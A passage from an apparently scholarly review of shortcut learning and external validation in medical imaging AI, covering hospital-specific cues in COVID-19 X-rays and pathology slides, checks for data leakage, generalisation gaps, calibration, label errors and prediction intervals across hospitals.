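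They then edited films by hand to confirm that the original networks used these cues. When they swapped the left-right markers in one pair of films, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive films, raised the odds about 700-fold. Random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects, so editing alone did not explain these changes.

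DeGrave and colleagues also argue that external validation alone "may be insufficient to detect poorly behaved models", because some shortcuts work at new hospitals too. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, on both internal and external films. In both datasets, patients were also positioned differently in positive and negative films. These findings show that such cues were available at the new hospitals, but not how much of the external accuracy came from them. The claim that only a minority of the networks' performance reflected real signs of COVID-19 is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

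Some cues will probably recur at most hospitals. According to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, one is the direction of the X-ray beam, which typically differs between severe and mild cases of COVID-19. A cue that works at every hospital may still cause harm. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube. It could then score well at every hospital on films of patients who already have a tube, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis.

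A small fall in performance on external data can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on 509 X-rays, cropped to the chest, from the two Spanish repositories in Dataset II. Its AUROC fell only from 0.886 to 0.827 on X-rays from Germany and the United States. But all the external COVID-19 X-rays came from two repositories and all the external pneumonia X-rays from two others. If the training and external COVID-19 repositories had anything besides the disease in common, such as newer equipment, the network could have relied on it in both tests. Testing on an external dataset in which each hospital supplied both groups would have given stronger evidence. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek recommend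 collecting training data this way.

### Hospital signatures and correlated biology in pathology

Many pathology models learn from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of over 20,000 digital slides from 24 tumour types. Different hospitals prepared, stained and scanned the slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise the submitting hospital for six cancers, with average AUROCs from 0.964 to 0.998. Standardising the colours made the hospitals only a little harder to recognise, and the averages stayed above 0.85 with every method they tried. In *Biased data, biased AI*, researchers could identify the hospital with more than 86% accuracy using a network trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides, compared with 70% using one trained on non-medical images. This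 suggests that the network learned differences between hospitals while learning to classify cancers.

Howard and colleagues measured how much this inflates results. They split the slides into three groups in two different ways, each time training on two groups and testing on the third. In the ordinary split, slides from one hospital could fall into several groups. In the stricter split, each hospital's slides stayed in a single group, and an optimisation program chose the groups so that each had a similar share of, for example, mutated tumours. Across 58 features of patients and tumours, the AUROC was on average 0.069 lower with the stricter split. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable under the stricter one.

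The pattern of losses makes biological sense. Performance mostly stayed similar for tumour grade and hormone receptor status, which affect how tissue looks. It fell from 0.798 to 0.507 for genetic ancestry in breast cancer, and from 0.589 to 0.485 for progression-free survival in one type of lung cancer. Both vary between hospitals because hospitals serve different populations. Scores for some mutations dropped well below 0.5, but these mutations are rare, and Howard and colleagues warn that chance may account for part of such changes. Their split can also hide a real biological association found at only one hospital, and it cannot reveal a cue that all TCGA hospitals share.

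Taking the training and test data from different hospitals doesn't help when the shortcut is biological. A University of Warwick press release from March 2026, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes a study led by Muhammad Dawood in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. One example is the cancer gene BRAF, whose mutations often occur alongside microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which tumour cells fail to repair certain errors in their DNA. A network can learn to recognise MSI and predict a BRAF mutation from that, which makes its prediction unreliable for a patient who has one without the other.

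The two probably go together at most hospitals, so a stricter split or an external validation might not reveal the problem. BRAF status in colorectal cancer was among the features that passed Howard and colleagues' test. Dawood and colleagues instead measured accuracy within subgroups, such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers, and found that it fell substantially. Some fall is normal because patients within a subgroup vary less, so the comparison with a simple baseline is easier to interpret. For certain biomarkers, the networks reached just over 80%, while the tumour grade that pathologists already record gave around 75% alone.

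### Five checks for independence

The first check is to search for duplicates between the training and test data and between different test sets. Comparing files byte by byte finds exact copies but misses images that someone has resized or saved again. A common alternative is to reduce each image to a perceptual hash, a short code for its coarse pattern, and look for similar codes. This works badly on medical images that all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position. Vangala and colleagues tried it on a chest X-ray collection in which other checks found no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images.

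They had more success by shrinking each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and computing the correlation between every test image and every training image. They counted a correlation of 0.98 or more as a copy and found 460 copies in the brain collection. A stricter limit of 0.995 still gave 432, so the result hardly depends on the exact limit. It also helps to run any such search on a collection without copies, to see how many false alarms it produces. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) acknowledges that its search has not been proven to detect every kind of altered copy, and the same is probably true of most other searches. No search for copies will detect that two different images come from the same patient.

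Second, the team should trace each image's original source, hospital, patient and label, then tabulate source against label. If one source supplied nearly all the diseased cases, the team can reject the test without running a network. Missing patient identifiers can sometimes be recovered. Vangala and colleagues matched the brain images to an earlier release that included identifiers, and found that the 3,064 images came from only 233 patients. Often, though, the records no longer exist. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* used four public collections, some with incomplete identifiers, and states that it cannot guarantee separate patients in those cases. Even good records can omit the relevant cue, such as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai.

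The third check is to train a network to predict the site from the image. As with a membership model, success is a reason to reject a test set only if site and disease also go together in the test data. If all the external films come from one hospital, the team can try to predict the ward, the machine or the direction of the beam instead. It should also test these networks on the external films, as DeGrave and colleagues did, to see whether the cue is still recognisable there. This check cannot show whether the disease model uses the cue, and failure is only weak evidence that no cue exists, since a better network might find one.

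Fourth, the team can hide the diseased region. For pneumonia, they would cover the lungs on every film, train a new network on what remains, and test it on the external films with the lungs also covered. If the network still detects pneumonia, something outside the lungs predicts the label in both the training and external films. Testing the finished model on covered films is less informative, because they look very different from the films it was trained on. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* lists this severe shift as a limitation of its own masking test.

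Covering the lungs misses cues inside them, such as contrast or sharpness that differs between scanners. It can also raise false alarms, since the rest of the film may contain real signs of illness and the outline of the cover may reveal the shape of the lungs. Swapping a single suspected cue between films, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, tests the finished model more directly. Saliency maps can suggest which cue to swap, but are poor evidence by themselves. In Asare's study, the maps passed a basic test of whether they depended on what the network had learned, but often failed to locate the tumours that experts had outlined.

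The last check is to compare the disease model with a model that receives only the suspected cues, such as Zech and colleagues' hospital averages, Vangala and colleagues' file properties or the tumour grades in the Warwick study. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this for image quality, with networks that each respond to only one cue. These networks could separate positive from negative films by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

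For an external validation, the team should fit the cue-only model on the training data and then score it on the external data. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the cue no longer predicts disease, so the disease model's external accuracy must come from something else. A score well below 0.5 means that the cue's association with disease has reversed, which makes the test especially demanding. If the cue-only model still scores 0.80 and the disease model 0.83, the external result is little evidence that the disease model recognises disease. Even when the two models score equally, though, the disease model may be relying on something other than the cue. The main weakness of this check is that someone has to suspect the cue first.

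### Estimating external performance without external data

Ong Ly and colleagues developed a method that does not require a list of suspected cues, or even an external dataset. In Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, the idea is to destroy everything a doctor could use and see what a network can still learn. They randomly shuffle the pixels of each X-ray, which removes all anatomy but keeps the overall proportions of dark and bright. They do the same to the time points of heart recordings and to the words and letters of clinical notes. Then they train a new network on the shuffled data. If it beats guessing, they attribute the excess to shortcuts and subtract it from the internal AUROC:

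$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{internal}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

They compared this estimate with the measured external AUROC for 11 pairs of training and external data. The table shows six of them. (Some estimates differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.)

| Data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated external | Measured external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
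| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge notes, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the internal AUROC was 0.20 higher than the external AUROC, and the estimate was 0.04 lower. The estimate was closer than the internal AUROC in eight of the 11 pairs, which is a good record for a method that needs only the training hospital's data. A shuffled AUROC of 0.80 or more is also a clear warning about a dataset. But external performance may still be lower than the estimate, because shuffling also destroys cues that depend on shape or position, such as the height of the shoulders, and the method can't subtract their effect.

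The method makes the opposite error, counting a real sign of disease as a shortcut, when the disease itself changes the overall brightness or signal strength. This may have happened with the heart recordings, because one of the two conditions was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often makes the electrical signal stronger.

The formula also gives the same estimate for every external hospital. If a model relies on a cue that survives shuffling, the estimate will be too low for a hospital that shares the cue and too high for one where the cue is reversed. A team with external data can check for this by testing the shuffled-data network on shuffled external cases. When Ong Ly and colleagues did this, the average AUROC was 0.52, so most of what these networks had learned did not help on external data. The AUROC for the heart recordings was 0.60, so some of the signal carried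 over, whether it was a shared shortcut or a real sign of disease.

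## Measuring the fall in accuracy at new hospitals

The generalisation gap is a model's performance on internal test data minus its performance on external data, by the same measure. An AUROC of 0.90 internally and 0.84 externally gives a gap of 0.06, and a negative gap means the model did better on the external data. Explaining the gap is harder than calculating it, because the two test sets usually differ in patients, labels and size. A model's AUROC can also stay about the same at a new hospital while most of its alarms become false.

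### How large the published gaps are

Reviews mostly find that performance falls only slightly at new hospitals. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Only 109 tested a model at another institution, and 77 of those allowed a direct comparison with the internal result. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Of the 77 studies, 60 (78%) reported a fall of 10% or less. The studies had different tasks and measures, so the 6% is not specifically a fall in AUROC.

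Another radiology review, by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), covered 86 algorithms. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues report in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) that 81% of these did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC. Their own review found only six eligible studies of CT and MRI models, with a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. They also conclude that specificity falls most, but this rests largely on one model. Of the four studies that reported specificity, two found that it rose and one that it fell by a single point. The fourth, of a model that detects neck fractures, found that it fell by 24 points.

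There is less evidence outside radiology. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies of models, most of which diagnose Parkinson's disease, using brain scans, voice recordings, gait and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies tested a model on an independent dataset, and only ten of these gave comparable internal and external results. Performance fell in eight of the ten and rose in two. Among the six that reported accuracy, the change ranged from a loss of 29.0 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. Pinto Neto and Pinho decline to estimate a typical fall from so few studies.

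Some studies that tested several networks under one protocol found larger gaps. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took three networks trained on mammograms from Duke University and tested them at Emory University. The AUROC for malignancy fell from 0.84 to 0.74, from 0.88 to 0.69 and from 0.88 to 0.80, an average drop of 0.12. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on each of three public collections of retinal photographs. The average AUROC was 0.913 on held-out images from the training collection and 0.702 on images from the other two.

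Rafferty and Rajan (2025) report the largest falls, in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public chest X-ray datasets and tested every network on all four. To make the datasets more comparable, they kept only films taken with the beam passing from back to front and matched the labels to six shared categories. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven networks.

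| Trained on | Tested at Stanford | Tested in Boston | Tested at NIH | Tested in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.81 (internal) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Boston | 0.52 | 0.86 (internal) | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| NIH | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 (internal) | 0.82 |
| Spain | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 (internal) |

The external results average 0.63, against 0.88 for the internal ones. Other researchers have measured much smaller gaps between the same institutions. Chapagai and colleagues' NIH-trained network lost only 0.033 at Stanford, where the NIH-trained networks in this table lost 0.39. Ong Ly and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for the move from Boston to Stanford, compared with 0.52 here. These studies used different films, findings and training procedures, so the gap depends on more than the two hospitals. An AUROC close to chance is also surprising for findings such as fluid around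 the lungs. It would be worth ruling out a mismatch in how the researchers processed the images or matched the labels before attributing the gap to the hospitals.

Chance also affects the accuracy measured at a new hospital. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101 are closely related networks, and when trained on Stanford films they had similar internal AUROCs of 0.816 and 0.831. On the Spanish films, ResNet101 scored 0.880 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.543. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network with only one random seed, so a second run might have given different results. Some findings were also rare in the Spanish test set. Only 48 of the 20,817 labels in the Spanish data were for a collapsed lung, so the tenth of the data reserved for testing would have contained about five such films. Collapsed lung still counts as much towards the average AUROC as any other finding.

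A model can perform much worse on one external dataset than it did on internal data, and better on another. Kutlu and Çolak (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, trained models to detect abnormal heart sounds in recordings of children, then tested them on two other collections. The first mixed recordings from different equipment and places, mostly of adults, and the second had 1,000 clean recordings made under a single protocol. Their own network had an AUROC of 0.862 on internal data, 0.601 on the mixed recordings and 0.985 on the clean ones.

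Kutlu and Çolak attribute the gain to the clean, carefully selected recordings rather than to better generalisation. The scoring also contributed, because they averaged the predictions of five copies of the network on the external data but used only one copy's prediction for each internal recording. Single copies had a median AUROC of 0.918 on the clean recordings, so comparing single copies on both datasets would still show a rise, but only about half as large.

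### What AUROC leaves out

Two of the chest X-ray networks trained at Stanford had a higher AUROC on the Spanish films than on films from Stanford, but both would have been nearly useless in Spain at the thresholds chosen at Stanford. ResNet101's AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.880, while its specificity fell from 0.564 to 0.100. EfficientNetV2-S's AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.869, while its specificity fell from 0.676 to 0.156. Both networks had a sensitivity above 0.98 in Spain, but only because they flagged almost every film.

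This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more healthy films cross the threshold. If it lowers every score, the model misses disease instead, as Chapagai and colleagues' network did with edema at Stanford.

A modest fall in AUROC can also accompany a large change in errors. The breast-mass network with the smallest fall lost 0.08. At the threshold Moffett and colleagues chose at Duke, it correctly cleared 35 of 42 benign cases there (83%), but only 33 of 76 at Emory (43%). Its sensitivity rose from 81% to 96%, so it missed a smaller share of cancers but raised false alarms on a much larger share of benign cases.

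In the glaucoma study, specificity fell from 0.870 to 0.506 on average and sensitivity from 0.831 to 0.726. Specificity was worst for networks trained on the ACRIMA image collection and tested on another, RIM-ONE DL, where they correctly identified only 19% of healthy eyes. The ACRIMA images were too easy to classify. In 13 of the 15 networks trained on them, the scores separated diseased from healthy eyes perfectly on the images used to choose the threshold, so many thresholds were equally good and the choice between them was arbitrary. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the lost specificity, although a large loss remained when they left out the networks trained on ACRIMA.

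### From specificity to false alarms

The neck-fracture model in Suleman and colleagues' review shows what such a change would mean for a hospital. On the internal test its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 94%. On an older group of injured patients, the sensitivity was 86% and the specificity 70%. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on both and on the disease frequency $\pi$:

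$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The table assumes that 5% of scanned patients have a fracture, which is 50 in every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 scans | Internal test | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 42.5 | 43 |
| Fractures missed | 7.5 | 7 |
| False alarms | 57 | 285 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 43% | 13% |

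The model finds as many fractures as before, but radiologists must now check about 328 alarms instead of 100. With more than six false alarms for every real fracture, they may start to ignore the alarms. Reporting only sensitivity would have hidden this problem.

The PPV would also have looked much better on the study's own test set. Suleman and colleagues describe a comparison of 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without. When half the patients have a fracture, 74% of the alarms would be correct even with a specificity of 70%. The specificity is also uncertain because the group is so small. If the 70% comes from 35 of the 50 patients without a fracture, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%, and the PPV at a 5% fracture rate could be from 9% to 19%.

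### Calibration under shift

A model can rank patients almost perfectly and still give misleading probabilities. On the clean heart recordings, Kutlu and Çolak's network had an AUROC of 0.985, but its average predicted probability of an abnormality was only 0.64 for abnormal recordings and 0.23 for normal ones. The average over the whole collection was about 56%, although 80% of the recordings were abnormal, so a doctor who took the probabilities at face value would have expected far too few abnormal recordings.

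If only the disease frequency has changed, there is a simple correction. Suppose that a well-calibrated model comes from a hospital where a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, and the new hospital's share is $\pi'$. The new odds of disease for each patient are then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the model gives a film a 50% probability of disease (odds of 1) at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, correcting for a frequency of 2% at the new hospital lowers the odds to 0.08 and the probability to about 7.5%. This correction leaves the order of the films unchanged, so it cannot raise the AUROC.

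Disease frequency also affects average precision, a common measure that summarises the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased across all thresholds and is one way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives an average precision equal to the disease frequency. One network scored 0.783 on the clean heart recordings, which was slightly worse than guessing. The best score on the mixed recordings, 20.5% of which were abnormal, was 0.412, about twice what guessing would give.

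Rafferty and Rajan found that the area under the precision-recall curve fell more often, and by more, than AUROC. But pneumonia made up about 8% of the labels in their Stanford data and under 3% in their Spanish data, so part of the difference in precision-recall area between two datasets could come from label frequency alone.

### Labels and reference standards

The labels in the external data may be less accurate than those in the internal test, or follow different rules. Suppose that a share $a$ of the films labelled "diseased" are really healthy, and a share $b$ of those labelled "healthy" are really diseased. If these errors have nothing to do with the model's scores, a model with a true AUROC of $A$ will appear to have

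$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

With $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.05$, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82, so the model would seem to have lost 0.08 at the new hospital when only the labels were worse. If instead the internal test has the poor labels and the external data have clean ones, the measured AUROC rises, which probably contributed to the gain that Chapagai and colleagues saw in Hanoi.

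Such errors are common in public chest X-ray data, because programs extract many of the labels from radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan show an example that the program labelled as pneumonia even though the report states there is no sign of it. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of the Stanford and Boston labels disagreed with many of them.

The networks in the breast-mass study predicted both malignancy, which a biopsy had confirmed, and the type of edge around each mass, which is a radiologist's judgement. One radiologist had labelled the edges in Duke's training and test images, while several had labelled those in Emory's images. The AUROC for edge type fell by 0.29 on average, more than twice the fall for malignancy. Moffett and colleagues consider disagreement between radiologists a likely contributor and trust the malignancy results more.

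Rahman and colleagues also tested their glaucoma networks on a fourth collection, G1020, and got an average AUROC of 0.493. The same kinds of network averaged only 0.523 even when trained and tested within G1020, so distribution shift is unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers had first checked G1020 by measuring the optic cup, the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, which glaucoma enlarges. The ratio of cup to disc separated eyes labelled with glaucoma from the others with an AUROC of just 0.526. Either the labels depend on something that is not visible at the optic disc, or the researchers' image processing removed the relevant signs. Checks like these are worth trying when an external result is near 0.5, before concluding that the model has failed.

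Even a small labelling decision can reverse the sign of a gap. In the heart-sound training data, experts had marked 131 of 2,531 recordings as "unknown" because they could not confidently rule out a murmur. Kutlu and Çolak first counted these recordings as abnormal. When they excluded them and retrained the network, the internal AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.948 and the AUROC on the clean recordings fell from 0.985 to 0.893. The AUROC on the clean recordings had been 0.123 higher than the internal AUROC, but was now 0.055 lower.

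### Inflated internal results and selective publication

The gap also grows if the internal result is too high. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a study of brain scans in which placing slices from the same person in both the training and test sets inflated accuracy by about 26 percentage points. A model tested this way would seem to lose about 26 points on new patients, even at its own hospital. The glaucoma collections lack patient identifiers, so a patient's two eyes may be split between the training and test sets. Rahman and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their gap.

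Choosing the best of many models has a similar effect. The highest internal score is partly due to chance, and that part will not carry over to another hospital. A team can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of internal data and measuring its performance on another.

Small samples make the measured fall in accuracy uncertain. The Duke test set had 78 images, and the 95% interval for the first breast-mass network's AUROC ran from 0.74 to 0.94. Moffett and colleagues note that the Duke and Emory intervals overlap for every network. Overlapping intervals don't prove that a fall is due to chance, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. If the Emory estimate was about as precise as the Duke one, the interval for the first network's fall of 0.10 would run from a rise of 0.04 to a fall of 0.24. All three networks did worse at Emory, but they were tested on the same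 patients, so these results are not independent.

The balance between diseased and healthy cases matters as well as the total. Moffett and colleagues had a second external set, from the company iCAD, in which 447 of the 449 masses were malignant. An AUROC calculated with only two benign masses gives almost no evidence of how well a model separates the groups.

Collins and colleagues suspect selective publication, which probably makes the average published gap too small. Kelly and colleagues suspect it too, because so many of the studies they reviewed report high performance both internally and externally. Pinto Neto and Pinho warn that the studies reporting both figures are self-selected. Nobody knows how many failures went unpublished, so a developer should not treat the 6% in Kelly and colleagues' review as the fall to expect from a new model.

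### Splitting a fall into parts

A team with individual scores and labels from both hospitals can separate a badly placed threshold from a loss of ranking. Kutlu and Çolak did this by comparing several thresholds, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold $t$ on the development data and measure the balanced accuracy on the internal test, $B_{\text{int}}$.
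2. Apply the same threshold to the external data to get $B_{\text{ext}}(t)$.
3. Find the threshold $t^*$ that gives the highest balanced accuracy on the external data, $B_{\text{ext}}(t^*)$.
4. Split the fall as follows:

$$B_{\text{int}} - B_{\text{ext}}(t) = \underbrace{B_{\text{int}} - B_{\text{ext}}(t^*)}_{\text{remains at the best threshold}} + \underbrace{B_{\text{ext}}(t^*) - B_{\text{ext}}(t)}_{\text{due to the threshold}}$$

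At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one of the standard networks had a balanced accuracy of 0.823 internally and 0.640 on the mixed recordings, a fall of 0.183. The best possible threshold raised the external figure only to 0.674. The threshold therefore accounts for 0.034 of the fall, and the other 0.149 would remain at any threshold because the network no longer ranked the recordings well enough.

Another network detected only 0.4% of the abnormal recordings in the clean set, and its balanced accuracy was 0.502, close to chance. The best threshold for that set raised balanced accuracy to 0.902, so nearly all of the failure came from the threshold. A hospital could correct the threshold with a modest number of labelled local cases. It would need those cases, because the threshold that worked best on the children's recordings still gave 0.502 on the clean set.

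Step 3 chooses and scores the threshold on the same labeled external cases, so it overstates how much of the loss a hospital could recover, especially in a small sample. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by choosing new thresholds on 10% of the external images and testing them on the other 90%. Specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but sensitivity fell from 0.726 to 0.609, so balanced accuracy rose only from 0.616 to 0.639. Balanced accuracy on the internal data was about 0.85, so the new thresholds recovered roughly a tenth of the loss.

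The rest of the fall may reflect a different patient mix rather than worse performance on any kind of patient. To estimate this effect, the team divides the internal patients into groups, measures performance in each, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the external hospital's patients. This average is the performance the team should expect if only the proportions had changed.

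Invented figures for two age groups can illustrate this for the fracture model, whose specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Suppose that 90% of the healthy patients in the internal test were under 65 and that 90% of those in the external test were 65 or older.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal specificity, under 65 | 97% | 95% |
| Internal specificity, 65 and over | 67% | 85% |
| Internal specificity, all patients | 94% | 94% |
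| Expected with the external age mix | 70% | 86% |
| Observed externally | 70% | 70% |
| Fall due to age mix | 24 points | 8 points |
| Fall within age groups | 0 points | 16 points |

In case 1, the model works exactly as it did before, and the developers could have found its weakness in older patients in their internal data. In case 2, something else has changed for patients of the same age, such as the scanner or the way radiologists define a fracture. The overall figures of 94% and 70% are the same in both cases.

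This method works only for characteristics that both hospitals record, and it needs enough internal patients in every group. If the internal test included just five healthy patients over 65, the expected specificity would be very imprecise. If it included none, researchers couldn't separate the effect of age from that of the hospital.

A third approach is to remove one suspected cause and measure how much the gap shrinks. The glaucoma collections differ in colour, so Rahman and colleagues adjusted every image to match the average colour and contrast of the training collection, then retrained the networks. The external AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.755 while the internal AUROC hardly changed, so the gap shrank by about a quarter, from 0.211 to 0.155. Training with stronger random changes of colour and brightness helped by almost the same amount.

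Colour therefore probably contributes to the gap, but "a quarter" is only a rough estimate of its share. A different colour correction, which balances the red, green and blue channels, gave no improvement. Rahman and colleagues identified the most successful method only after seeing the external results. Even that method reduced sensitivity at the original thresholds from 0.726 to 0.653, while raising specificity.

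### Why the size of the gap is not a verdict

A model that guesses at every hospital has a gap of zero, and a real model can also have a small gap because it does poorly on the internal test. In the glaucoma study, InceptionV3 had the smallest average gap (0.179), mainly because it did worst on the internal test. EfficientNet-B0 had a slightly larger gap (0.185) but a higher external AUROC (0.739 against 0.712). A hospital choosing between them should compare their external AUROCs and their errors at its own threshold, rather than their gaps.

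The gap may also be small because data from both the first and the external hospital contain the same shortcut, as with hospital B in the invented marker example.

Conversely, a large gap does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. IAIA-BL, one of the three breast-mass networks, was trained on images in which a radiologist had outlined some of the masses, and it was penalised during training for using the surrounding tissue. Moffett and colleagues measured how much of the network's strongest response fell inside the box radiologists had drawn around each mass. The share was 94% at Duke and 100% at Emory, yet the AUROC for edge type fell from 0.95 to 0.63. They conclude that reliance on the background does not explain the fall.

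The boxes at Emory were looser, which makes a high share easier to reach, and the measure cannot detect a misleading cue inside the box. But the fall has several possible explanations other than a shortcut. About 80% of the Duke test images came from one manufacturer's machines, and all the Emory images came from another's. The Emory patients were younger, and different radiologists had labelled the edges. To attribute the fall to a shortcut, a researcher would have to show that changing the suspected cue changes the model's output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 films.

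## Why success at several hospitals does not settle the next one

Testing at more hospitals helps overcome the limits of a single external result, but less than the number of hospitals suggests. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no set of good results justifies calling a model "externally valid". Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so researchers should measure how much a model's performance varies rather than ask whether it has passed validation.

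### Patients, measurements and time

Hospitals can apply the same criteria and still see quite different patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At the nine largest centres, patients' mean age ranged from 43 to 56. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

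Differences between patients can explain much of a fall in performance. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the external median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the external patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and therefore harder to rank. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) reports a similar result for a model tested at five hospitals in turn, where predictions were worse than in the internal test at four. When the researchers compared only patients who resembled the development patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four hospitals but not at the fourth.

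Measurements vary even when the patients are similar. One network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split of its data. Matching patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls reduced the AUROC to 0.67. Some of that loss is reasonable, since age and a recent fall raise the risk of a fracture. But matching on the scanner and the urgency of the order as well reduced it to 0.52, so the network was little better than guessing once these clues were gone. The network could do much worse at a hospital that assigns its scanners differently.

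Human judgement adds more variation. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52. A model fitted to rough measurements can also do worse at a hospital that takes them more carefully, because the same number no longer means the same thing.

Over time, a model's calibration often deteriorates before its ranking of patients does. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, was tested on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Using a model can also make its predictions less accurate, since a warning that leads doctors to prevent a death will look like a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues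 therefore recommend testing a model at the site where it will be used and monitoring it afterwards.

### The average hospital and the next one

Suppose a finished chest X-ray model has AUROCs of 0.88, 0.85, 0.90, 0.79 and 0.86 at five outside hospitals. The mean $\bar{A}$ is 0.856 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.042. With $k$ hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$\bar{A} \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

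where $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier from the t-distribution, 2.78 for five hospitals. The interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.91. It describes the average over all hospitals of this kind, but a sixth hospital needs to know what it can expect for itself. For that it needs the 95% prediction interval:

$$\bar{A} \pm t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The 1 under the root represents variation between hospitals, and the $1/k$ represents uncertainty about the mean. This interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.98, so the model's performance at the sixth hospital could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect.

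More hospitals reduce the two kinds of uncertainty very unequally. The table assumes that the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Hospitals tested | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for the next hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.94 |

After a model has been tested at 100 hospitals, its mean performance across hospitals is known almost exactly, but its result at the next hospital is still uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction because the hospitals themselves differ.

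The formula assumes that the next hospital resembles a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. If the first five are university hospitals and the sixth is a rural clinic, the interval may be far too narrow. The formula also assumes that AUROCs follow a bell curve, which can't be quite right for a number that never exceeds 1. Doing the calculation on the log-odds of the AUROC and converting back gives an interval of 0.69 to 0.94, so the lower limit is only rough.

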